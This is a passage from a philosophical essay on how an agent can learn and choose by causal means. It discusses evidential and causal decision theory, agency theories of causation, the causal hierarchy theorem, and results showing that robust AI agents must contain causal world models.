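P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | do(X), Z)

In the smoking example, the craving is Z. The risk of cancer is 0.35 with the craving and 0.05 without it, whatever the agent does. Averaging over the population gives 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.14, the same figure that surgery gives.

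Christiano concludes that the evidential and causal theories agree under two conditions. The agent's beliefs must satisfy the independencies that the causal graph implies. The agent must also evaluate "I make decision X after receiving inputs Z" rather than "I make decision X", which omits relevant facts about its situation. It can then ignore everything upstream of its decision, including the workings of its own mind, which it could not have modelled in full.

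Christiano's argument has the same limits as the tickle defence. One commenter pointed out that an agent may be unable to introspect on parts of Z. Because it doesn't know the values of those parts, it has no good reason to ignore the correlations that run through them. Another noted that the equation only helps with actions that have nonzero probability given Z. Christiano accepts that the theories differ when an agent's decision correlates with other facts through something other than physical causation, as when someone runs an identical copy of the agent. He thinks this favours the evidential theory.

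Another objection concerns where the agent gets its beliefs. The graphs A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independencies, so the agent can't tell which is right from statistics about A, B and C alone. One reply in the discussion is to add the agent's decision to both graphs, with an arrow from it to A. The decision then correlates with C in decision → A → B → C but not in decision → A ← B ← C. The graphs therefore differ statistically exactly where the difference matters to the choice, and an agent that knows which one fits its own decisions doesn't need any further causal fact.

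This is a good reply if the agent already has the right probabilities for its own decisions, but often it has only records of what other people did. Suppose doctors gave a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, and more of the treated patients died. Another doctor, who will decide for different reasons, can correctly say that these figures aren't her own conditional probabilities. But she still has to work out her own, and it is hard to see how she could without asking why the earlier patients got the drug.

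A commenter raised a similar problem for prediction markets. People sometimes decide whether to support a policy based on what traders expect to happen if the government adopts it. If governments adopt the policy only in good times, the forecast will look favourable even if the policy does nothing. So the traders' conditional probability can be accurate and still be the wrong one for a voter to use.

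### When it is best to do nothing

Vassend, whose article appeared in the philosophy journal Ergo, objects to the evidential theory without relying on Newcomb cases or common causes. Suppose your computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes. You know nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave the computer alone, for two reasons:

- Leaving it alone doesn't change the probability that it works.
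- Trying to repair it, in any way open to you, lowers that probability.

These claims are enough to settle the choice even if you have no precise probabilities. Vassend argues that an evidential agent can't accept both of them. The natural evidential reading of "doesn't change the probability" is that P(works | leave alone) = P(works), and the natural reading of the other claim is that P(works | repair) < P(works). But the overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities for the separate acts:

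P(works) = P(works | leave alone) × Q(leave alone) + P(works | repair) × Q(repair)

where Q gives the probabilities of the acts. If one term equals the average and the other is below it, the average would have to be lower than itself. For example, suppose the computer works with probability 0.9 if you leave it alone and 0.4 if you tinker with it, and there is a 20% chance that you will tinker. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Leaving the computer alone then raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, although all you did was go to the cinema.

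Vassend assumes only that some assignment Q of probabilities to people's own acts would fit their other beliefs, not that people actually make such assignments. The contradiction arises only if Q gives tinkering a probability above zero, so an agent that is certain it will leave the computer alone can accept both claims. This does little to avoid the problem, because the agent then has to rely on probabilities conditional on an act it is certain it won't perform.

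Causal theorists avoid the problem because their baseline is the behaviour of the undisturbed system rather than an average over acts, and doing nothing leaves the causal graph unchanged. Vassend's formal example has the same structure as a heating system with a valve that should be open on cold days and closed on warm ones. If half the days are cold and the valve is in the right position 95% of the time, the house is comfortable 95% of the time. Forcing the valve open or shut cuts its link to the weather, so the house is comfortable only half the time.

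In one reply Vassend considers, an evidential agent adds its act to the graph and uses a new set of probabilities, in which the chance of success given "leave alone" equals the chance of success in the undisturbed system. Vassend answers that the agent then needs two probability distributions, and that the difference between them is naturally causal because one describes the system by itself and the other describes it with the agent interfering. If the agent could obtain its probabilities by any method, it could copy the results of surgery and call them conditional probabilities, and the two theories would no longer differ.

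An evidential agent could also accept that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works. Vassend grants that this is consistent and gives the right choice, but sees a real drawback, since going to the cinema doesn't improve a computer. The reply seems good enough for choosing, because the agent only has to compare leaving the computer alone with tinkering, and its experience of the computer so far is experience of leaving it alone. The objection does show that the evidential agent can't express the thought that an act makes no difference to a system. Without this thought, it can still make the right choice, but it can't give the ordinary explanation of why the choice was right.

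### Causes as means to ends

Causal concepts might come from acting for ends, in which case an agent would not need them to recognise means. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it would be rational to do A for the sake of B. If the second is right, an agent starts with a criterion for means and builds its causal concepts from it.

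Peter Menzies and Price proposed the best-known theory of this kind, the agency theory, in 1993. On this theory, roughly, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They compared causation to colour, which we understand partly through its effect on normal observers.

Price assesses effectiveness using probabilities from the agent's point of view. When Coco considers eating chocolate, he treats the act as his own free decision and not as a symptom of his physical state. The correlation between chocolate and migraines then disappears, because it depended on that state leading people to eat chocolate. The correlation between chocolate and enjoyment remains. For Price, causal correlations are those that remain when the agent views its act this way.

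The obvious objection is that the theory is circular. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward pointed out that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, so the theory explains causing one thing in terms of causing another. Fernandes notes that Price's version is especially vulnerable to this objection because he describes the agent's point of view as assuming an independent causal history for the act.

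Menzies and Price replied that we know from direct experience what it is to bring something about. From early childhood we want things, act, and get them. A child learns "red" by seeing red things, without a definition, and could learn "bringing about" in a similar way. This answers the charge only as it applies to the meaning of the words. Someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing and then sees the light change has the same experience whether or not the button works, so some apparent examples of bringing something about are false. The agent can't identify the false ones from the experience alone. It also has to check what happens when it doesn't press.

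*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) gives the theory a form that relies less on experience. Lewis had argued that nothing deserves to be called "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain how confident a rational person is. Price treats causation the same way, holding that a belief is causal partly because it constrains the conditional probabilities an agent uses to decide. On this view, the causal and evidential theories describe the same practice. Price says that if taking one box really is evidence for the million from the agent's own standpoint, the problem involves strange causation and both theories recommend one box. In more realistic cases he agrees with the causal theorists, and argues that evidential theorists should too.

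Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick. Price and Liu answer them with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett imagined that whenever he said "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turned out not to contain a bill. In the example, he does this for several months, investigates, and finds no ordinary explanation. He thought it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of two pence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. A causal theorist will say that Dummett is wasting his money because the letter is already written.

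Price and Liu ask how a causal theorist knows that saying "Click!" isn't a cause. If she relies on a rule such as "causes never come after their effects", she has to explain why rational people should always follow that rule, even when ignoring it reliably gives better results. If she instead says that causes are whatever it is rational to use as means, she can't use causation to show that Dummett is irrational. Dummett could narrow the disagreement by tossing a coin to decide when to say "Click!". If the bills still stayed away, the correlation would have survived the removal of every ordinary causal influence on his act, and a causal theorist who defines causes by intervention would have to take backward causation seriously. If the bills came back, Dummett would have no reason to keep saying "Click!".

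Fernandes tries to remove the circularity by describing deliberation entirely in terms of evidence. On her account, A causes B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper when the agent's decision is good evidence that it will do what it decides, and its other evidence leaves open both what it will decide and whether B obtains. None of these conditions refers to causation. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, also rejects rival accounts that explain our freedom by a licence to form beliefs unconstrained by the evidence, arguing that they rely on an unexplained power to believe at will.

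Fernandes's main example is Tamsin, who takes her umbrella when she sees rain. Her decision is normally good evidence of rain, though taking an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Fernandes points out that the correlation exists only because Tamsin looks outside. If Tamsin has looked, her evidence already settles whether it is raining, so she can't properly deliberate about making it rain. If she hasn't looked, her decision isn't evidence of rain for anyone. Her decision is still good evidence that she will stay dry, so taking the umbrella causes her to stay dry. This argument uses the tickle defence again, this time to explain what causes are. Fernandes doesn't claim that it covers a perfect predictor, and she finds it plausible that standard Newcomb problems would involve backward causation.

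Fernandes argues that even if evidence depends on causation, her account is still informative, because we have an independent grasp of what it is to reason well from one fact to another. This answers the charge of circularity better than the appeal to experience does, at least for things people can decide on. The account is harder to apply to causes nobody could choose, such as events in the early universe. For these, Fernandes imagines an agent whose presence has no physical effects. If the past already settles the event, Fernandes breaks its evidential links to earlier states and keeps its links to later ones, which is very close to surgery. She justifies treating past and future differently by the fact that we remember the past and have nothing like memories of the future. The operation therefore isn't arbitrary, but an agent would need to have that asymmetry built in or discover it.

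The philosopher D. H. Mellor kept the connection between causes and means but reversed the order of explanation. He held that every cause is a means to its effects, just as it precedes them, explains them and is evidence for them. This was one of his reasons for thinking that a cause must raise the chance of its effect, since otherwise bringing about the cause would not be a way to get the effect. On Mellor's view, a volcanic eruption causes ash to fall whether or not any agents exist, and if someone could produce an eruption, it would be a means of getting ash to fall. His theory therefore does not depend on a hypothetical agent, but an agent still has to discover the causal facts.

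## Can an agent that starts with no causal knowledge learn it?

An agent with no built-in causal facts has to learn from experience what its actions lead to. It can watch what happens around it, or it can act and see what follows. Watching takes less effort and is safer, but it often doesn't show which of two related events causes the other.

Suppose an agent watches two yes-no variables, A and B, and records 1,000 cases.

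| | B yes | B no |
|---|---|---|
| A yes | 400 | 100 |
| A no | 100 | 400 |

B holds in 400 of the 500 cases with A, so P(B | A) = 0.8. It holds in 100 of the 500 cases without A, so P(B | not A) = 0.2. The agent wants B and is able to set A by hand. What it can expect depends on the causal graph:

- If A causes B, setting A to yes gives B a probability of 0.8.
- If B causes A, surgery on A removes the arrow from B to A, and B keeps the probability of 0.5 that it had anyway.

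Both graphs predict exactly this table. So does a graph in which a hidden variable C holds half the time, and A and B each match it about 89% of the time. In that graph, setting A would also leave the probability of B at 0.5. Watching another million cases would make the agent surer of the 0.8, but it still couldn't tell which graph is right.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this example is typical. Following Pearl, they sort questions into three layers. The first, seeing, covers what one observation indicates about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second, doing, covers what would happen if someone intervened, such as whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if things had gone differently,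 such as whether a headache that stopped after an aspirin would have stopped without it.

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, which are causal graphs where a fixed function sets each variable's value and all randomness comes from background factors. Every model determines the answers in all three layers. By the theorem, the answers in a lower layer almost never determine the answers in a higher one. For almost any model, another model has all the same answers about seeing but different answers about doing. The exceptions have measure zero, which means that a model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

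*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models that describe a system in coarser terms than its underlying mechanisms. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) contains a stricter result about inferring the effects of actions from observations, which holds without exception unless the agent makes assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues connect their theorem to an adage they credit to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "no causes in, no causes out". More data or computing time won't help an agent with only statistical premises reach causal conclusions.

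An agent that does make assumptions can learn some arrows by watching. It can assume, for example, that causes come before their effects. If A always happens first, B doesn't cause A, though a hidden C could still cause both. The agent can rule out C if it also assumes causal sufficiency, which means that its list of variables includes every common cause of the variables on the list. With both assumptions, it can conclude from the table that A causes B.

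With three variables, an agent can sometimes find causal directions without knowing what came first. Suppose it watches two fair coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one of them lands heads. The coins are independent overall, but not among the cases where the bell rang, because in those cases, if one coin landed tails, the other must have landed heads. Given causal sufficiency, the natural explanation is that each coin directly affects whether the bell rings.

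This inference also requires faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only because of how the arrows run, never because influences happen to cancel out. If the bell rings only when the coins match, ringing is independent of each coin on its own. An agent that assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that neither coin affects the bell.

Other assumptions concern the form of the influence. Additive noise models treat an effect as a function of its cause plus a random disturbance that is independent of the cause. A model that fits in one direction usually fails in the other, so the agent can try both and infer the causal direction from which one fits. *When Additive Noise Meets Unobserved Mediators* (Meier, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) explains why the standard methods fail when an unobserved variable lies between the cause and the effect. This seriously limits the methods,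 since most causes work through unrecorded intermediate steps.

No assumption about form would show whether A causes B or B causes A in the 1,000 cases, because swapping the names A and B leaves the table the same. A change of surroundings could help. Suppose the agent moves to a place where A holds 90% of the time because something there acts on A alone. If A causes B, B will hold in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. Otherwise B will stay at 50%. The agent can find this out just by watching, but it has to assume that the new surroundings don't affect B except through A.

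An agent could make all these assumptions without having any particular causal facts. But they are still assumptions about causes, so Cartwright's adage holds.

### When an act is an experiment

An agent that can set A can test more directly whether A causes B. Suppose it considers only two graphs, one where A causes B and one where B causes A, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It sets A to yes ten times, and B follows eight times. Each success multiplies the odds that A causes B by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After ten trials the odds are 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.87. Ten more trials with the same result would raise it to 0.98.

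This calculation treats the agent's act as an intervention. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, explains when data from one situation can guide a choice in another. He compares three "regimes". In the first, someone imposes a treatment, in the second, someone imposes a control, and in the third, uncontrolled influences determine who gets which. A person choosing between treatment and control often has data only from the third. She can use them if the outcome (Y) is independent of the regime (F) given the treatment received (T), so that the probability of the outcome for a given treatment doesn't depend on the regime. Dawid warns that this condition is often hard to justify.

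The records of an agent's own past acts can fail this condition too. One of Dawid's examples is a person with a headache who wonders whether to take aspirin. Suppose she has recorded 200 headaches, half of them severe, and that aspirin raises the chance of relief within an hour by 0.2 for severe and mild headaches alike. She usually takes it when the headache is severe, so her records look like this:

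| | Took aspirin | Relief with aspirin | Took nothing | Relief without aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 80 | 32 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 mild | 20 | 18 | 80 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 60 |

Suppose an agent's records show that her headaches went away 50% of the time with aspirin and 60% without it, so aspirin looks harmful. She made every choice herself without interference, but the severity of the headache affected both her choice and the outcome. If she recorded the severity, she can compare headaches of similar severity and see that aspirin helps. If she noticed only a vague urge to take aspirin, her records will mislead her. She could avoid the problem by tossing a coin to decide whether to take it. She would then take aspirin for half of the headaches at each level of severity, and would see relief in 65% of cases with it and 45% without it.

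Dawid distinguishes the treatment someone intends from the treatment that is applied. His "ignorability" condition requires, roughly, that once we know which treatment was applied, the intention gives no further information about the outcome. The condition fails for the headaches because intending to take aspirin is evidence of a severe headache, even if the bottle turns out to be empty.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour applied this kind of distinction to decision theory in 1994. They argued that evidential and causal agents can use the same formula, with ordinary conditional probabilities, and disagree only about whether the act is an intervention. An agent that thinks it is intervening conditions on "I set A to yes", which gives the same result as surgery, while an agent that thinks its act is an effect of the earlier state of the world conditions on "A is yes".

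This turns part of the dispute about criteria into a factual question about the agent, but the agent still has to answer it. It can do so by tossing a coin only if the coin has no connection to the outcome. Garrabrant said a designer would have to build this promise about randomness into an exploring agent.

### Drescher's schema mechanism

Long before his work on choice machines, Drescher designed a program that learns by acting. His 1991 book *Made-Up Minds* describes this program, called the schema mechanism, which he based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how infants learn. The program controls a simple simulated body with a hand and an eye, and starts without knowing what any of its actions do.

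A schema consists of a context, an action and a result. It predicts that if the context holds and the program takes the action, the result will follow. It isn't a rule about when to act, so the program can use the same schema for different goals. At first the program has only a blank schema for each basic action, with no context and no result. It fills these in by two kinds of comparison:

1. To find results, it compares how often something happens with the action and without it. Suppose a feeling of touch follows 10 out of 100 forward reaches but otherwise occurs only 1% of the time. Touch is still an unlikely result of reaching, but it is ten times as common with the action as without it. The program therefore creates a schema with touch as the result of reaching.
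2. To find contexts, it compares how often the schema succeeds under different conditions. Suppose the eye saw an object in front of the hand before 10 of the 100 reaches, and touch followed 9 of those but only 1 of the other 90. The program creates a more specific schema with the visible object in its context.

The program starts by comparing how often a result occurs with an action and without it. This comparison can pick out even a rare result, as long as the result is more common with the action. The program can't start by looking for reliable results, because reaching reliably leads to touch only in the right context, and it can't look for that context until it knows which result the context should make reliable.

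The program can add further conditions in the same way, and it can chain schemas together when the result of one supplies the context of the next. It can also posit conditions it doesn't observe. If a schema usually fails but tends to keep working for a while once it has worked, the program creates a new item to stand for the unobserved condition the schema depends on. This lets it represent an object that stays in place while the eye looks elsewhere.

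The program has no built-in facts about hands or objects, but Drescher did build in the following:

- a set of basic actions and a set of basic things it can sense
- the division of experience into contexts, actions and results, with results coming soon after actions
- the expectation that past rates will continue
- the comparison of what happens with the action and without it

This comparison is already a criterion for means-end links. It uses ordinary frequencies, as an evidential agent would, but it finds causal links as long as nothing hidden prompts the action. Once the program pursues goals, its actions depend more on its circumstances. If it reached out mainly when food was nearby, reaching and eating would go together partly because of the food. Refining the context corrects this if the program can sense the food. Otherwise, it has the same problem as the person with headaches who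 didn't note their severity.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) describes a more recent agent that also learns by intervening. Its designers dropped the common assumption that one set of causal relations holds everywhere. The agent explores to find out which relations hold and which hidden states switch them on and off, and it revises its combined graph as it goes. It generalised well to unfamiliar situations in simulated tasks and in a robot-arm task. Drescher's program attaches a context to a single action and result, whereas this agent attaches one to a whole causal graph, so its designers had to build in the idea of a causal graph, though not any particular arrows.

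### Choosing without knowing the graph

An agent can choose before it knows which graph is right, as Lewis's dependency hypotheses already allow. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, prove a version for an agent that doesn't know the causal mechanism behind its environment. The agent chooses as if it spread its probability over several causal graphs, used surgery to find the effects of an action in each one, and averaged the results:

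V(*a*) = Σ P(*g*) × [Σ P*g*(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)]

where the outer sum runs over the graphs *g*, the inner sum runs over the outcomes *o*, and P*g* gives the probabilities according to graph *g*.

In the example with A and B, let *p* be the probability that A causes B, and suppose that otherwise setting A has no effect on B. B is worth 10 to the agent, setting A to yes costs 2, and setting it to no is free. The values are:

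- Set A to yes: 10 × (0.8*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)) − 2 = 3 + 3*p*
- Set A to no: 10 × (0.2*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)) = 5 − 3*p*

The agent should set A to yes if *p* is above one third. If it starts with *p* = 0.5, it can set A to yes before doing any experiments.

The theorem doesn't explain where the agent gets its list of graphs or their probabilities. It also requires an axiom that Savage didn't need, that choosing an action amounts to intervening on a variable in the true graph. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues say that they are staying out of the debate between causal and evidential decision theory, but this axiom commits them to the causal side. They also assume causal sufficiency and that interventions leave the causal mechanism intact. So even an agent that knows nothing about which graph is right has built-in assumptions about how its choices act on any graph.

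The same researchers had already compared a causal agent with a simpler learner. *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2018) describes a simulated doctor who repeatedly chooses a treatment for a patient. One version of the doctor knew the structure of the causal graph and learned its probabilities. Another used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value based on the rewards that follow it. The causal doctor did slightly better in a test with 100 rounds, and the two did about equally well over 200 rounds. When the same choice recurs under the same conditions, a running estimate may be all an agent needs.

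### Coping with new environments

Causal knowledge matters more when conditions change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that copes with a wide range of changes to its environment. Each change is an intervention on the environment's variables or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent learns what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the most any policy could achieve. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret under any of these changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph, including its probabilities, for everything that influences the agent's utility.

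The example with A and B shows why. Suppose an agent sees A, has to guess B, and gets a small bonus for guessing "no". Normally it should guess "yes" when A is yes, whether A causes B or B causes A. Now someone sets A to yes in every case and tells the agent. If A causes B, the agent should still guess "yes". If B causes A, A no longer indicates anything about B, so the agent should guess "no" to get the bonus. An agent that gets this right because of how it learned, and not by luck, must have learned which variable causes the other.

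Choices can also reveal exact probabilities. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, work through an example in which an agent earns a reward for matching a variable Y, which is either 0 or 1. The agent chooses 0 if someone sets another variable, X, to 0, and chooses 1 if someone sets Y itself to 1. The two interventions can then be mixed, so that the one on X happens with probability *q* and the one on Y happens otherwise.

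The agent switches its choice at *q* = 5/7, where both choices must be equally good, so Y is 0 with probability 0.5. Y can be 0 only after the intervention on X, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) × 5/7 = 0.5, which gives P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 0.7. The same procedure gives P(Y = 0 | do(X = 1)) = 0.1. Because these probabilities differ, X influences Y.

Richens and Everitt's proof relies on strong assumptions:

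- The agent copes with interventions on all the environment's variables, including any that it can't observe.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so the agent can't simply do the same thing everywhere.
- The environment's variables include all their common causes.
- Whoever reconstructs the graph knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect its utility by way of the environment.

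There are also rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss some weak arrows. When the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good enough causal model can find policies with low regret.

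They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To assess these patients well without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem concerns the information in the policy of an agent that already copes with change, however the agent got that information, so it doesn't show that an agent can acquire causal knowledge from nothing. Richens and Everitt point out that training can't produce a robust agent if the training data leave the causal model undetermined. By the causal hierarchy theorem, an agent that has only watched one unchanging environment and makes no assumptions can't determine the causal model from what it has seen, so it could cope with all these changes only by luck.

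The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment suits diagnosis and prediction, but it excludes most actions people take as a means to an end. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a corresponding result without that assumption. The method in their shorter paper requires knowing in advance which variables the decision directly affects. It can then recover the rest of the graph, but not the probabilities of the action's direct effects. Those effects are the first step in most causal routes from an action to an end, so the method doesn't recover an important part of what an agent needs to know to choose an action.

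### Coping with new goals

An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with new environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that observe the complete state of a finite world. The agents receive goals with up to *n* steps. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a sequence of actions or find an engineer. The agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

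Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to another given state. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's choices determine P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent falls at most 10% short of the best possible chance, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of up to 1,001.

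The proof uses either-or goals. For example, an agent might have to try an action 100 times, choosing in advance whether to aim for a certain result at most 30 times or more than 30 times. Its choice shows which it treats as more likely, and varying the threshold narrows down the result's probability. The agent doesn't have to represent this probability explicitly or use it for planning, since the theorem concerns only what someone could work out from its choices.

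Agents whose goals are all one step away are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that these agents can choose perfectly without their choices giving any useful bounds on these probabilities. Drescher's agent between the fruit and the cliff could be one of them, because it only has to rank two moves.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on the results of random actions and then recovered a model of the world from each agent's choices. The models became more accurate as the agents achieved longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

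A model of this kind leaves out some causal facts. If one feature of the world influences another within a single time step, almost any set of probabilities for the agent's actions is consistent with either feature being the cause. The agent can therefore plan for any goal without knowing which one is. It would need to know which is the cause if something else might intervene on one of them. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to build in very little, since an agent can learn what its own actions lead to without knowing much of the mechanism in between.

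*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) obtains similar results from weaker requirements. The agent only has to do well on average and may choose partly at random. Nayebi treats each test as a bet. Suppose one side wins with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. An agent whose chance of success is at most 5% below the best possible can choose the less likely side at most 7.5% of the time. To do this well across many bets, it must distinguish the situations in which different sides win. If it sees only part of its world, it must remember the parts of its history that help it tell those situations apart. No theorem of this kind can show that the agent must notice differences that its goals never test.

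Nayebi gives the recovered probabilities a causal meaning only by assuming that choosing an action is approximately the same as setting it from outside. Any error in this assumption adds to the error in the model. The assumption is easiest to defend when the agent sees the complete state of the world, because nothing hidden can then influence both its choice and the result. When the agent sees less, it can draw wrong conclusions from its own records, as in the headache example. Nayebi also proves that even a perfect model of interventions doesn't generally answer questions about imagining, such as what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

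Programs that plan with learned models of their surroundings are still far from robust. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports tests in which even mild changes sharply reduced the success rate of most models. They could handle a few distracting objects but got worse quickly as the number increased. In a task called Push-T, the size of a model's prediction errors was a poor guide to whether its plan would succeed. These programs don't meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, so it doesn't settle whether they have learned causal structure. They may have, because a program can have a good model and still plan badly.

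### Watching someone else experiment

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2023 that a system can learn how to find causes from records alone. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, they trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert. The expert first experimented with a set of variables to find out which influenced which, then used the results to pursue a goal. The agents took no actions of their own during training. When they were later able to act, they experimented too, and they used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. The researchers also found that language models could pick up such strategies from a few examples with explanations.

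This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The recordings showed interventions and their results, so they contained more information than an agent could get by observing a system without any interventions. The agents learned a method for experimenting from these recordings, and they also gathered new interventional data when they were tested. The researchers had made sure that the expert's acts were interventions, but an agent that learned from records of ordinary human behaviour would have to work out which acts were.

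Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment on a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. Richens and Everitt think this representation looks much like a causal model. But game records are unusually favourable data, since they list every move and the rules never change.

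### Trial and error in Newcomb's problem

An agent that learns from its own rewards might seem to need no criterion, because it can repeat the actions that earned the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), by James Bell, Linda Linsefors and colleagues, examines agents that estimate the value of each action from the rewards that followed it and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. The environment responds both to the agent's actions and to its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action.

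Suppose a predictor knows that the agent currently takes one box with probability *p*, and fills the opaque box with the same probability. The agent's choice in a given round then gives no further information about the box, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more on average, as in the causal agent's calculation. As the agent learns this, it takes both boxes more often, so *p* falls and the predictor fills the box less often. If the agent rarely explores, it ends up with little more than $1,000 a round, whereas an agent that always took one box would get $1,000,000.

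Bell and colleagues proved that if an agent of this kind settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. In some environments, no optimal policy meets this condition, so the agent can't settle on an optimal one. In others, it normally doesn't settle on any policy.

The agent would learn to take one box if the predictor foresaw each individual choice with 99% accuracy, because its average rewards would match the evidential agent's expected values. Whether the predictor responds to individual choices or to *p*, the agent follows the average rewards in its records, as an evidential agent would. But when the predictor responds to *p*, the contents of the box depend on the policy, while the records compare single choices. Playing more rounds doesn't fix this. The designer would have to make the agent compare whole policies, and nothing in the agent's comparison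 of single choices would lead it to make that change itself.

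## Must an agent justify its criterion before it can use it?

A reward learner that compares single choices does so because its designer built that comparison in. It never asks whether this is a good way to find means to its ends. A more reflective agent might ask, and might refuse to use any criterion until it had a good reason to adopt one. It would never get started, for the following reason:

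1. To adopt a criterion for a good reason, the agent must judge that adopting it would serve its ends.
2. Adopting a criterion is an action and serving the agent's ends is an outcome, so this is a judgement about a means-end link.
3. The agent needs a criterion to judge whether a means-end link holds.
4. If it must first have a good reason to adopt that criterion too, it is back at step 1 with another criterion to justify.

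This is the regress of criteria. Whether it is a problem for an agent depends on whether we require the agent to have a criterion, to be justified in having it, or to be able to state the justification.

An agent has a criterion if something in it sorts actions into those that would serve an end and those that wouldn't. A bird that flies to a berry bush when it is hungry has one. On some views of justification, an agent can also be justified in using its criterion without having done anything to earn that justification, if natural selection or a careful designer gave it a criterion that works in its surroundings. The regress starts when we require the agent to work out a justification before it uses the criterion, because working one out already requires a criterion. An agent that can use its criterion first and justify it later avoids the regress.

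Drescher's *Good and Real* sketches computational models of choice and of reasoning about what would happen if something were the case. A machine that ran such a model would start working out the results of its actions as soon as someone switched it on, without first needing a reason to do so.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

The best-known illustration of this kind of regress is Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). It concerns belief rather than action. The two characters discuss an argument from Euclid:

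- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, because someone could accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows from them. Achilles adds D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then has to add E. Months later he has written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise tells him that several million remain.

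Achilles treats the step from A and B to Z as a missing premise. But inferring is something a reasoner does with premises, so adding C gives the Tortoise another premise and still leaves the inference to be made. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* reports a similar reading by the philosopher Peter Winch, who thought that learning to infer is partly learning to do something. He concluded more generally that no further set of rules can fully capture how to apply rules properly. Not everyone reads the dialogue this way. *Constructivism and particularism* remarks that many philosophers think it teaches something important, but that it is less clear what.

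### An agent that won't connect means and ends

The practical version of the puzzle concerns instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the view that people can choose means more or less rationally but that their ends can't be more or less rational. The view seems to ask very little of an agent, since it can want anything and only has to pursue it sensibly. Even so, a practical Tortoise could accept these two statements and leave its umbrella at home:

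- A: I want to stay dry.
- B: If I take the umbrella, I will stay dry.

The Tortoise asks why A and B give it a reason to take the umbrella. The philosopher James Dreier has formulated the rule it lacks: if you want something, and believe that doing a certain thing will get it for you, you ought to do that thing. Even if we persuade the Tortoise that this rule is true, it may fail to apply the rule to its own case, or it may conclude that it ought to take the umbrella and then not take it.

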